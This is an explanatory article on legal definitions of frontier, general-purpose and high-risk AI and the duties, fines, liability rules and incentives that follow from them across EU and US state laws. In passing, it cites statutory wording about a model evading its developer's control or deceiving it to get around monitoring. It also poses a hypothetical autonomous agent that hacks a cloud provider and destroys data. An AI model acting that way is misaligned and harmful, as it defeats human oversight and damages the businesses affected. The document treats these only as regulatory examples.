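# Legal definitions of AGI, frontier AI and high-risk AI: what they decide and who writes them

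## What a legal definition of AI does, and the terms in dispute

A legal definition of artificial intelligence (AI) is the passage in a law, regulation or contract that determines which programs, products and companies the rest of the text applies to. These definitions differ between jurisdictions. Suppose a company trains a general-purpose AI model, the kind of program behind a chatbot, using 5 × 10^25 arithmetic operations. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations has "high impact capabilities", which places it in the class of models "with systemic risk" (European Commission, *Article 51*). California's SB 53, a statute of September 2025, defines a "frontier model" as one trained with more than 10^26 operations (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The company's model would therefore be regulated in Europe but not covered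 by California's frontier statute.

The wording of a legal definition determines who has duties. In California, a company whose model falls below the frontier threshold does not have to publish the transparency report required when a frontier model is released, and the state only encourages frontier developers to report safety incidents involving such models. In Europe, the same company must notify the European Commission, the EU's executive body, and the Commission's *Article 52* gives it two weeks to do so.

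Those two weeks run from when the model meets the condition or when it becomes known that it will. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 52*, a law firm's annotated copy of the provision, includes the reasoning for this timing, which is that companies reserve computing capacity long in advance and so can know before training ends that a model will cross the threshold. In California, too, a company becomes a "frontier developer" when it begins training, based on the computing power it intends to use. The count includes later fine-tuning (further training that adapts a finished model) and reinforcement learning (training by reward). If the company in the example used a little more than another 5 × 10^25 operations to improve its model, it would have a frontier model in California without having trained a new one.

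The European presumption of systemic risk is rebuttable, but the burden of proof is on the developer. It may argue in its notification that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk, and if the Commission finds the argument insufficiently substantiated, the classification stands. For models below the threshold, the burden falls on the Commission, which can designate a model on its own initiative by applying a list of criteria. The developer can then ask for a reassessment, but only after six months and only with new reasons. California's definition does not let a developer remove a very large model from the category by showing that it is harmless, or a state official add a smaller one by showing that it is dangerous.

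### Models, systems and the companies behind them

An AI model is the trained program itself, before anyone builds it into a product. An AI system is a working product or service built on one or more models. The European Commission says that an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks with some independence, typically contains a general-purpose model, and that it counts as a system because it usually has an interface. The Commission says "typically" because "AI agent" has no legal definition. Under the EU Act, the strict duties for high-risk uses apply to systems, and the duties concerning systemic risk apply to models.

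These terms do not mean the same thing in every law. Article 3 of the EU AI Act defines an "AI system" as a machine-based system with some degree of autonomy that infers from its input how to generate outputs that can influence physical or virtual environments. California's legislature used almost the same wording to define an "artificial intelligence *model*". A drafter who copied a duty and its vocabulary from one statute into the other would therefore regulate something different.

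The statutes also define developers and deployers differently. A developer, called a provider in EU law, makes a model or system and puts it on the market. A deployer is an organisation that uses an AI system in its own work, such as a hospital that buys a diagnostic program; the EU definition leaves out individuals who use AI privately. In California's SB 53, though, to "deploy" a model is to make it available to others, which the developer does. A company becomes a developer in California when it starts training a large enough model, while a provider in the EU must also place its model on the market or put a system into service under its own name.

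Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOPs), which are single calculations on decimal numbers. The figure 10^25 is a one followed by twenty-five zeros. The laws differ slightly in what they count, since the EU counts floating-point operations and California also counts operations on whole numbers.

### Use, model and ability

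Regulators sort AI into three kinds of category. "High-risk" is a category based on use. EU law imposes strict duties on high-risk systems because of their "intended purpose". The Act defines this as the use the provider specifies in its instructions, technical documentation and advertising, so a sales brochure can affect a company's legal position.

"Frontier" describes a model or its developer. Most US statutes identify frontier models by training compute, and some also consider the size of the company. SB 53, for example, reserves its heaviest duties for frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The EU's "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk" and the "dual-use foundation model" of a 2023 US executive order are related terms. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research organisation, treats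 the three terms as attempts to solve the same problem, but not as synonyms.

"AGI" (artificial general intelligence) and "superintelligence" name levels of ability. In the usual research sense, AGI matches people across a broad range of mental tasks, and superintelligence far exceeds them at almost all of them. No agreed test exists for either, and people's view of what counts as human-level intelligence changes. The legal scholar Paul Weitzel writes in *Defining Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that in 1958 the computer scientist Allen Newell thought a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellect. After a computer beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, Kasparov called it "as intelligent as an alarm clock". A 1958 statute covering machines capable of "complex" intellectual tasks would have faced the same change in what people consider complex.

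*Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, the same institute's literature review, covers 101 definitions of 69 terms for advanced AI. Its appendix lists nineteen definitions of AGI based on the tasks a system can perform, three based on its economic competitiveness, and six definitions of "frontier model". Two of those six use training compute. One gives 10^26 FLOP as an example, and the other starts at 2 × 10^24, fifty times lower. The model described at the start of this section is a frontier model by the lower figure but not by the higher. The other four definitions give no compute figure and depend on how a model compares with the best existing ones, or on whether it has abilities that could threaten public safety.

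The total of 101 somewhat overstates the problem for lawyers. Researchers define terms to build a technology or study its effects, as well as to regulate it, and a researcher describing a long-term goal can tolerate more vagueness than a company facing a fine. But research terms are also used in law, and courts in many jurisdictions read legal terms by their ordinary meaning, so a judge might well take "frontier AI" in a sense that no engineer intended. The review also notes that a contested word can still be useful in policy, since environmental policy exists even though people disagree about the boundaries of "the environment".

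### Proxies, and how definitions miss

Legislatures that regulate advanced models are worried about danger, but nobody can directly measure the danger of a model that does not yet exist. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 111* reproduces the EU drafters' acknowledgement that people may understand a model's full capabilities better after its release. Lawmakers therefore use a proxy, something easy to measure that stands in for danger. Training compute suits this purpose because developers can estimate it before training and others can check it afterwards.

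The weakness of compute thresholds is that compute is a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* warns that definitions with several layers of proxies tend to stop serving their purpose. One cause is Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people treat it as a target. Another is that better training methods let developers build highly capable models with less compute. But defining capability directly can give a less stable standard. The EU's threshold is a proxy for high-impact capabilities, defined as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. That benchmark shifts whenever someone releases a better model, while the threshold stays fixed until the Commission changes it.

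A speed limit shows how a proxy can be inaccurate. Its purpose is to prevent dangerous driving, and speed is the proxy. A limit of 100 km/h is over-inclusive because it prohibits a careful driver from doing 110 on a dry, empty motorway at noon, which the legislature had no reason to prevent. It is also under-inclusive because it allows a driver to do 95 on ice in thick fog. Raising or lowering the limit reduces one kind of error but increases the other.

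Legal definitions of technology have sometimes covered too much or too little. In the 1990s the United States restricted exports of "high-performance computers" and set the threshold at 195 million theoretical operations per second. Ordinary commercial machines soon passed it. According to the literature review, the threshold was revised six times within a decade, while the controls hampered American manufacturers and did less and less to keep computing power from adversaries. The Outer Space Treaty, drafted in the 1960s, was too narrow. It banned placing weapons of mass destruction "in orbit", and Soviet engineers developed a system that could send nuclear weapons through space without technically putting them into orbit.

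Even AI, the most basic term, is often defined badly or not at all. Weitzel collected a hundred definitions of AI from the laws, strategies and agreements of sixty-two jurisdictions and international bodies, and concluded that a quarter of the jurisdictions use wording that would cover a sundial or a dollar-store calculator. Another third do not define AI. His finding is about wording, not enforcement, but loose wording can do harm even if no regulator would pursue a sundial. O'Shaughnessy (2022), in *One of the Biggest Problems in Regulating AI Is Agreeing on a Definition*, describes a task force that the New York City Council set up in 2017 to examine the city's automated decision systems. One city agency objected that the proposed definition might include formulas in a spreadsheet. By the end of its eighteen months, the task force had narrowed its goal from examining the systems to defining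 them.

Limiting the law to complex modern systems reduces over-inclusion but makes the law under-inclusive again. O'Shaughnessy's example is the algorithm British regulators used to assign school grades in 2020, after the pandemic forced them to cancel exams. It used decades-old statistical methods but raised the same worries about bias that people associate with far more elaborate systems. He would start with a broad definition and narrow it only where enforcement requires it or where the harm is peculiar to complex systems. Weitzel would instead have legislators decide, for each field they regulate, whether to err toward over-inclusion or under-inclusion.

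### Rules and standards

A legislature could replace a numerical speed limit with a duty to drive at a speed reasonable for the conditions. Lawyers call the fixed limit a bright-line rule and the duty a standard. With a rule, drivers know in advance what speed is legal, and the police need only a radar gun to enforce it. With a standard, the same speed can be illegal in fog and legal on an empty motorway, but drivers may not learn whether they complied until an officer or a judge decides, and two judges may decide differently.

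President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, since revoked, used both a standard and a numerical threshold. The standard was its broad definition, which covered models that showed, or could easily be modified to show, high performance at tasks posing a serious risk to security, such as helping non-experts make biological weapons. The threshold was a compute figure that applied to the order's reporting duties until the Department of Commerce had written detailed technical conditions. A developer could check in advance whether a model would exceed the threshold, but to know whether it met the broad definition, the developer would have had to train and test it, then argue about what "high" and "serious" mean.

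Drafters can also combine the two. In the EU, a model above the compute threshold falls into the systemic-risk class unless the developer rebuts the classification, and the Commission can apply its criteria to add a model below the threshold. This gives most developers a clear answer and allows for unusual cases, but leaves some uncertainty for developers whose models are just under the threshold.

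### Who writes the definitions

Legislatures write definitions into statutes, and agencies write more detailed ones into regulations. Standards bodies supply technical terms and tests. In the EU, they write harmonised standards at the European Commission's request, and a company that follows one is presumed to comply with the law. Companies write definitions too, sometimes because a law requires it. SB 53, for example, requires large frontier developers to define the thresholds they use to judge whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk. The parties to a contract can define a term such as AGI for their own purposes. Officials also issue guidance. The Commission's guidelines on the term "AI system" divide the definition into seven elements but are not binding, as the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur points out. Courts resolve disagreements over what the definitions mean.

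A legislature passes statutory definitions, and it can empower an agency to issue regulatory ones. An agency usually has more technical expertise and can revise its text faster, although a revision in the United States can take several months to several years. A statute is slower to change, but it has more democratic legitimacy and is safe from several legal challenges that can overturn a regulation. Many regimes use both, with a general definition in the statute and a precise one in the regulation.

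An American dispute about electric motors shows what can happen when an agency defines a term that a statute leaves unclear. Congress had passed an energy-efficiency law whose definition of "small electric motor" left some doubt about how powerful a small motor could be. In 2010 the Department of Energy issued a regulatory definition that ran from a quarter of a horsepower to three. The manufacturers' trade association sued, arguing that motors of between one and three horsepower were not small. In 2011 a federal court found the statute ambiguous and the department's reading reasonable, which was enough to uphold the rule under the doctrine of the time, known as *Chevron* deference. The Supreme Court abandoned that doctrine in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). A court today would ask which reading was more faithful to the statute, unless Congress had explicitly given the department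 the power to define the term. Legislators who want an agency to keep a definition of "frontier model" up to date therefore have reason to state that power explicitly in the statute.

The EU's legislators gave the Commission the power to amend the compute threshold by delegated act, a rule that changes details of a law within limits the law sets. California's legislators considered a similar power, which would have let the Attorney General adjust by regulation which developers the bill covered. They removed it, according to a committee analysis from the California State Assembly, and instead required a yearly report in which the state's Department of Technology can only recommend changes to the Legislature. The first report is due by January 1, 2027.

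In preparing that report, the department must consider how early a developer can tell whether the law will apply to it, how simple the question is to answer, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. These criteria favour a numerical threshold. The department must also recommend definitions that keep to the actual frontier of AI development, and a fixed threshold does worst on that requirement.

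## What the definition switches on: duties, fines, liability and incentives

How accurate a fixed threshold needs to be depends on what happens to a company that crosses it. Under California's SB 53, a developer with annual revenue below $500 million that releases a model trained with more than 10^26 operations has to publish a short transparency report, even if the model is harmless. The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) requires seven items in the report, including a way to contact the company, the model's release date, the languages it supports and its intended uses. The company may put them in a system card, the description that developers commonly publish with a new model. Reporting on a harmless model therefore takes its developer perhaps a day, whereas a ban at the same threshold would keep the model off the market.

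Suppose ten companies train models above a legal threshold, and only one of the models is dangerous. If the law requires a report that costs each company $100,000, the nine companies with harmless models spend $900,000 unnecessarily, and the state gets early notice of the dangerous model. If the law instead imposes a ban that makes each company lose a product worth $500 million, those nine companies lose $4.5 billion. The ban might still be worth it if the dangerous model could kill thousands of people, but the legislature would then have good reason to pay for a more exact definition, with tests of each model and a way to appeal.

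The bans already in Article 5 of the EU AI Act cover particular practices, such as manipulating people in ways that cause them significant harm or are reasonably likely to, rather than systems of a certain size or general ability. Proposals to ban superintelligence, some of which carry criminal penalties, have to describe a technology that does not yet exist.

A threshold written for reporting can also be used later to impose heavier obligations. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which rewrote the state's RAISE Act, copied California's compute and revenue thresholds almost word for word. It also bars large frontier developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement on file. The statement contains only names, addresses, owners and contacts, and the penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day. This is far from a licence, but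 if a later legislature let officials refuse a filing, definitions borrowed from a transparency law would determine who may operate in the state.

### Duties and penalties by category

The Illinois row in the table below draws on the state Senate's version of SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, and on lawyers' accounts of the law the governor signed in July 2026. The other rows are based on the statutes.

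| Category | Main duties | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| EU: high-risk system | Providers manage risks, control data quality, keep technical documentation and logs, design for human oversight and have the system assessed before sale. Deployers follow the instructions and monitor the system. | €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (the lower figure for small and medium-sized firms) |
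| EU: general-purpose model with systemic risk | Developers test the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, secure the model and report serious incidents. | €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher |
| California SB 53: frontier model | All frontier developers publish transparency reports and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. Large ones also publish and follow a safety framework and send the state summaries of risks from internal use. | $1 million per violation, for large frontier developers |
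| New York RAISE Act, from January 1, 2027: frontier model | The Californian duties, but with 72 hours to report incidents. Large developers also file a disclosure statement and pay a share of the regulator's costs. | $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, for large frontier developers |
| Illinois SB 315: frontier model | Similar duties, with 72 hours to report incidents. Large developers also pay for a yearly independent audit, from January 1, 2028 at the earliest. | $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one |

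European fines grow with a company's revenue, unlike the American ones. For a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue, a 3% fine is $600 million, while California's maximum for one violation is $1 million. Amendments to SB 53 cut California's maximum from $10 million, according to the California State Assembly analysis. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that New York also lowered its maximums, which had been $10 million and $30 million.

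In California and New York, the duties also cover more developers than the penalties do. Every frontier developer has to report a critical safety incident, but the penalty clauses name only large frontier developers. A frontier developer with $400 million in revenue that hides an incident therefore breaks the law without risking those penalties. Anyone who copies these statutes should check that the duty and its penalty use the same defined term.

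SB 53 has a similar mismatch in its whistleblower protections, which cover employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. The protections define catastrophic risk in terms of a "foundation model", a broadly trained general-purpose model of any size, while the rest of the law uses "frontier model". An employee of a frontier developer can therefore be protected for warning about one of the company's smaller models, even though the company has no duty to report an incident involving that model.

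Illinois is the only one of the three states that makes developers pay for an outside audit, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that the requirement starts on January 1, 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later. In the Senate's version, neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the findings. The auditor sees unredacted documents, and the developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days. A slightly misplaced threshold does little harm when it triggers only reporting, but it is expensive when it triggers an annual audit by experts in frontier models. Illinois requires the audit only of companies above the revenue line.

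The penalty clause in California's SB 53 covers missing documents, misleading statements, unreported incidents and a developer's failure to comply with its own framework. A developer that follows its framework, reports on time and still contributes to a disaster owes no penalty under the law, and victims who want compensation have to sue in civil court.

### How a category reaches a civil court

New York and Illinois expressly bar private lawsuits over violations of their frontier laws. California's law doesn't expressly bar them, though only the Attorney General can seek its penalties, and it lets covered employees sue over retaliation, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini points out. The California and New York laws leave other legal remedies in place, so a victim can still sue for negligence, but must prove that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the damage.

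The legal category can help a victim prove carelessness. Suppose a developer's safety framework promises that two people must approve any access to a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The developer lets one engineer act alone, and a thief exploits this to steal the model and uses it to shut down a hospital. SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to comply with its own framework, so the developer has broken a statute. Under California's Evidence Code, courts presume a lack of due care if the violation caused the injury, the injury came from the kind of event the statute was meant to prevent, and the victim belongs to the group it was meant to protect. The developer can rebut the presumption by showing that it acted as a reasonable company would have.

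Many breaches would fail the causation test. A company that files an incident report three weeks late has broken the law, but the delay will seldom have caused the original injury. It is harder to predict how a court would apply the test about the kind of event. SB 53 concerns catastrophic risk, so a developer could argue that the legislature meant to prevent only very large disasters and that a single hospital's losses fall outside the statute's purpose. The hospital would answer that the theft of a dangerous model is the same kind of event whatever the size of the loss. In New York and Illinois, a developer could add that a court should not let plaintiffs use negligence claims to get what the legislature refused to give them directly.

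A category can also protect a company through a safe harbour, which frees firms that meet certain conditions from some or all liability. California's SB 813 went through several versions of this idea, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). By March 2025, the bill, in the words of the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Multistakeholder regulatory organizations* (2025), "provides civil immunity" to models certified by private bodies that the Attorney General would designate. A developer sued over an injury could win by showing, as an affirmative defence, that its model was certified at the time.

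The next version replaced the defence with a rebuttable presumption that the developer of a certified model had used reasonable care. This was much weaker than immunity, since a plaintiff in a negligence case already has to prove carelessness, and the certificate would mainly have raised the amount of evidence needed. Later amendments removed the presumption too. The law California enacted in September 2026 has no safe harbour. It requires a state agency to set criteria by 2028 for designating independent auditors, but developers do not have to hire them. In a lawsuit over harm, passing such an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action". Failing to follow one of the standards does not by itself create liability.

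Caps on damages work differently, because they limit what a careless company pays. The United States has capped liability for nuclear accidents since the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which also makes reactor operators carry insurance and contribute to a shared fund. None of the three state frontier laws caps damages. The Illinois General Assembly considered stronger protection for developers in SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026). Under that bill, a frontier developer would have been liable for "critical harms" only if it caused them intentionally or recklessly, not through ordinary carelessness, provided it had published a safety protocol and a transparency report and followed the protocol. A developer that already had a similar protocol could instead have qualified by agreeing to be bound by the EU's safety requirements or by letting a federal agency evaluate its models.

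Fortune (2026) reported in April that OpenAI backed SB 3444 while Anthropic supported a rival bill, SB 3261, which would have made developers liable when their models caused a child's death, injury or severe emotional distress. Experts told Fortune that SB 3444 was unlikely to pass. The Senate sent it back to the Assignments committee on May 22, the day of its latest deadline (Illinois General Assembly, *SB3444*, 2026). The legislature instead enacted SB 315, which does not include SB 3444's liability shield.

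Voluntary commitments can affect a negligence case even when no statute requires companies to keep them. If a company below the revenue line promises to test each model for its ability to help with cyberattacks and then skips the test, a plaintiff can use the promise to show that the company knew about the danger and considered the precaution practical. If most competitors run such tests, the plaintiff can also point to industry custom. The California Legislature supplied some evidence of custom when it found, in SB 53, that the major developers already treat published safety frameworks as best practice.

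Following industry custom does not settle whether a company took reasonable care, however. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), an American appeals court held tugboat owners responsible for barges lost in a storm because their boats lacked working radios to receive weather warnings. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but the court ruled that a whole industry could fall short of reasonable care. A frontier developer that kept every promise in a weak framework could lose a negligence case on the same reasoning.

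The European Union's new Product Liability Directive mostly avoids these questions because it treats software as a product, whether the software is a chatbot, a high-risk diagnostic system or an ordinary navigation app. It exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. Member states must put the directive into national law by December 9, 2026, and it applies to products that reach the market after that date. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective, that damage occurred and that the defect caused it, but not that the company was careless. Member states may not cap the company's liability.

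The AI Act's categories can still affect how a claimant proves a defect. Under the product directive, a court must presume that a product was defective if the claimant shows that it broke mandatory safety requirements intended to protect against the type of damage the claimant suffered. High-risk systems are subject to many more of these requirements than most other software. In 2022 the Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive that would have made it easier to link breaches of the AI Act to injuries in negligence cases, but in 2025 it announced that it would withdraw the proposal. The product directive compensates only individuals, not businesses, and excludes damage to property used exclusively for professional purposes.

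### A cyberattack on either side of a billion dollars

California, New York and Illinois define "catastrophic risk" in nearly identical words. It is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must also give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evade the control of its developer or user, or act without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or certain serious crimes. The definition excludes risks from information that people could readily find elsewhere, from lawful activity of the federal government, and from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm.

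Suppose a large frontier developer's model, acting as an unsupervised agent, breaks into a cloud company's network and destroys the data of hundreds of businesses. Nobody is hurt. In one version, the property damage is $900 million, and in the other it is $1.1 billion.

| Duty or claim | $900 million | $1.1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Framework and risk assessment before the attack | Required | Required |
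| Incident report in California | Normally not required | Required within 15 days of discovery |
| Incident report in New York and Illinois | Normally not required | Required within 72 hours |
| EU incident report, if the model has systemic risk | Required if the harm to property is serious | Required if the harm to property is serious |
| Negligence claims by the damaged businesses | Available | Available |
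| The same claims if Illinois had passed SB 3444 | Available | Barred, unless the developer was reckless or failed the bill's conditions |

The state reporting duties change because one kind of "critical safety incident" is harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about, and the attack's $900 million in damage is too low to qualify. Most of the other kinds require death or bodily injury, but one covers a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. If the agent had done that, the developer would have to report it even if the attack had caused no damage. The EU's definition of a serious incident includes serious harm to property but doesn't set an amount.

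The reporting deadlines can start before anyone knows the exact damage. New York's 72 hours can begin once the developer has enough facts for a reasonable belief that a critical safety incident has occurred, so an initial estimate of $900 million that grows to $1.1 billion would start the 72 hours partway through the recovery. The total also depends on which losses count. Property includes intangible property, which may well cover the destroyed data, but a fall in the victims' share prices does not count. It is less clear whether sales lost while systems were down are a "loss of property", and $300 million of such losses could decide whether the developer has to report.

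Human involvement can matter more than the amount of damage. If a criminal gang had directed the model at each step, the attack would have had meaningful human oversight, so even $5 billion in damage would fall outside the definition unless the model also escaped someone's control. A drafter worried about criminals who use AI tools would need to remove the requirement that human oversight be absent for cyberattacks.

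The businesses' civil claims do not depend on the billion-dollar line, but they would be difficult in both versions. The businesses would have to prove that the developer's carelessness caused the attack, and American courts often refuse compensation for financial losses that do not result from physical injury or property damage. In California, according to the law firm Pillsbury, a state law in force since January 2026 prohibits defendants from using the AI's autonomy as a defence. In Europe, the Product Liability Directive would not help, because the claimants are businesses.

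Under SB 3444, a merely careless developer could have been financially better off if a disaster was larger. The bill's critical harms began at 100 deaths or serious injuries or at $1 billion in property damage. The developer could have faced claims for all of a $900 million loss, but another $100 million in damage would have removed its liability for everything. A fixed cap avoids this because the developer's liability stops rising but does not fall.

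### Why companies might want to be on one side of a line

Good evidence shows that companies adjust to stay below legal thresholds. In France, many labour rules begin to apply at 50 employees, and the economists Luis Garicano, Claire Lelarge and John Van Reenen found an unusual number of firms just below that size. After the United States restricted exports of powerful AI chips to China in 2022, Nvidia sold a modified chip there, the A800, whose data-transfer speed was below the limit. Regulators tightened the rule the following year. In both cases, the threshold was easy to measure and companies gained a lot by staying under it.

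It is so far only a prediction that AI developers will hold training runs just below 10^25 or 10^26 operations. The American laws give them a fairly weak reason to do so. A $1 million penalty is at most 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company large enough to owe it, and a larger model may bring in far more than the cost of compliance. The EU's percentage fines and the cost of a full set of safety evaluations give a stronger reason, especially to a developer whose model would only just cross the threshold. Lawsuits could matter more than fines or compliance costs, but damages have no fixed maximum, so a company cannot know in advance how much it might owe.

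Companies have also kept products out of markets because of regulation. In 2024 Meta declined to release a multimodal version of its Llama model in the EU, blaming the unpredictability of European rules. This shows that a large developer will forgo European users, but the decision concerned data protection more than the AI Act, so it does not show that a compute threshold would have the same effect. Moving offices would do little to help a developer avoid these laws, because New York's law covers frontier models developed, deployed or operating even partly in the state, and the EU Act covers foreign companies that sell in the EU. To avoid either law, a developer has to give up customers.

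Companies also have some reasons to want to be above a threshold. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI named the industry group they founded in 2023 the Frontier Model Forum, so they evidently did not regard "frontier" as a damaging word. It is less clear whether a legal version of the label would attract investors or customers. New York's regulator will publish a list of the large frontier developers that have filed disclosure statements, and a company might well cite its listing to corporate buyers as a credential. California's legislators seem to have expected something like this with SB 813, which requires the agency to state prominently that its criteria for auditors are not a state endorsement of any AI system.

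A safe harbour that applies only above a threshold would make crossing it much more attractive. SB 3444 defined a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations or with computing costs above $100 million. A developer slightly under the compute threshold could therefore have gained protection by spending more on its next model, the opposite of the incentive regulators usually want a threshold to create.

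The duty to follow one's own framework probably also encourages companies to write vaguer ones. A state attorney general can enforce a promise of two-person approval, monthly tests or an outside review, but can enforce almost nothing in a promise to "consider appropriate measures." New York's law counters this by requiring developers to describe "in detail" how they handle each topic, whereas California's requires only a description of how they "approach" it.

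## Drawing the line by use: high-risk systems

The EU AI Act's high-risk category depends on use, so a simple machine-learning program that scores people for loans is high-risk, while a holiday planner built on the most powerful model on the market is not.

AI can qualify as high-risk under Article 6 of the Act either because it affects the safety of certain regulated products or because its provider intends it for a use on a fixed list. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May, gives the fullest official account of how these rules should work.

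These guidelines were still a draft as of 20 November, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), so the Commission can still change the readings that follow. They were due by 2 February, as Bollard, King and colleagues noted in *High Risk AI System Guidance Published* (2026). Secure Privacy, a compliance vendor, reports that the Commission extended its consultation from 23 June to 23 July and planned to adopt the final text by the end of the year. Even the final guidelines will not be binding, because only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively.

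### Safety components of regulated products

Annex I of the Act lists EU product-safety laws, which cover goods such as medical devices, toys and lifts. An AI system is high-risk through this route only if it is a safety component of a product covered by one of those laws, or is itself such a product, and the law requires an outside body to assess that product. If the manufacturer may check the product alone, the AI system in it is not high-risk under Annex I, whatever it controls.

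The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), Regulation 2026/1744, narrowed this route when it amended the Act in July 2026. Its recitals explain that the old definition of "safety component" was too unclear for providers to apply and risked making too many systems high-risk. Under the new wording, a component fulfils a safety function if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of persons or property. AI that serves only convenience, efficiency or similar purposes unrelated to safety does not qualify, unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

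A lift might have two AI functions. One detects a person standing in the doorway and stops the doors, so it is a safety component. The other predicts where the next passenger will call from and sends the empty car there, which is performance optimisation. But if a fault in the prediction software could make the car move with its doors open, that software is a safety component too. Manufacturers and regulators will probably argue about which failures are realistic enough to count. The rule on dangerous failures mentions only health and safety, so optimisation software that could ruin a warehouse's stock without hurting anyone would apparently not be a safety component.

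The Omnibus made two smaller changes to this route, according to the text reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). An outside assessment no longer counts toward high-risk status if the product needs it only for reasons unrelated to health and safety, such as radio interference. The Commission can also limit overlapping duties where a product-safety law already protects people at least as well as the AI Act, and it has until 2 August 2027 to specify those cases.

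### A closed list of uses

Annex III names eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services and benefits, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes. Only particular uses within each area are high-risk. In employment, they include recruiting people, deciding on promotion or dismissal, allocating tasks according to personal traits, and monitoring performance.

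Small differences in use can determine whether a system is high-risk. Software that evaluates a person's creditworthiness is high-risk, but software that evaluates a company's is not. The European Commission would exclude the latter even when it assesses an owner who is backing the company's loan. An accounting firm that uses AI to meet its legal duty to detect money laundering acts on its own behalf, not for the police, so its software falls outside the law-enforcement uses. The same software might fall within them if a police force commissioned the work.

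A provider cannot avoid the high-risk category by requiring an employee to approve each output, because the Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. The list of high-risk uses is exhaustive, so a dangerous use missing from it is not high-risk until the Commission adds it by delegated act. The Act requires a yearly review of whether the list needs changing.

### The exception, and how profiling defeats it

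Under Article 6(3), a system intended for a listed use can still fall outside the high-risk category if it meets any one of four conditions. The examples in this table come from the Commission's draft.

| The system's task | Qualifies | Does not qualify |
|---|---|---|
| A narrow procedural task | Sorts school applications by the grade applied for | Labels visa documents "useful" or "less useful" |
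| Improving the result of a completed human activity | Flags contradictions in finished work | Checks a decision and offers a substantially different one |
| Detecting patterns in past decisions, or departures from them | Looks for inconsistencies in completed checks of benefit claims | Infers criteria from past decisions and proposes a new assessment |
| Preparing for an assessment | Finds the legal provisions relevant to a benefits claim | Recommends an outcome for the claim |

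The exception exists for systems that pose no significant risk of harm, but the European Commission says that providers do not have to assess that risk separately. Meeting one of the conditions is enough, even if some risk remains. The Commission also says that providers must read the conditions narrowly, and in light of the principle that an exempt system does not materially influence the outcome of a decision. Providers therefore still face much of the question of risk. A provider that shows its software performs a small, well-defined task may still have to explain why the result does not materially affect what a human later decides.

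A provider also cannot avoid the high-risk classification by splitting a system into modules that seem harmless on their own. If one module extracts data from welfare applications, another compares the data with a list and a third produces a recommendation, the Commission treats the combination as one system. It treats AI agents the same way when their linked actions together serve a listed purpose. A module keeps its exemption only if it is genuinely separable and its output does not materially influence the examination of an individual case.

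An Annex III system that profiles people cannot use the exception. The Act takes its definition of profiling from EU data protection law, which defines it as automated processing of personal data to evaluate personal aspects of someone, such as their health, reliability or performance at work. Sorting people by age or height is not necessarily profiling, because it need not involve any judgement about them. Profiling customers to sell them shoes does not by itself make a shop's system high-risk, because the rule applies only to systems on the Annex III list.

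The Commission gives two examples from hiring that differ mainly in whether the system profiles people. The first system checks anonymised records of past hiring decisions for signs of bias, and is exempt. The second looks for departures from a company's usual hiring patterns and also evaluates the personal characteristics of the recruiters who conduct interviews. It might otherwise have met the condition on decision patterns, but it is high-risk because it profiles the recruiters, even though they are not the applicants.

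### The provider judges its own system

A provider can use the exception without official approval. Before selling the system, it must document its own assessment. Under the draft, this should state what the system is for, why it falls under Annex III, which condition it meets and why it does not profile anyone. The provider must also register the system in an EU database and give the assessment to a national regulator on request. Regulators can reclassify a system, order corrections and fine a provider that misclassified one to avoid the rules.

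The database will include systems whose providers claimed the exception, so a cautious employer can look up a product there before buying it. But a provider that concludes Annex III does not cover its system at all has nothing to register. The least cautious classifications may therefore be the hardest to find, and regulators will have to learn of them from complaints, advertisements or their own inspections.

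### One hiring tool in three versions

Suppose a company sells software to employers that receive more job applications than their staff can read. The first version converts CVs into a standard layout and stores them in a database. It uses a language model to work out which part of each CV belongs under which heading. If it followed only fixed rules written by programmers, it might not be an AI system.

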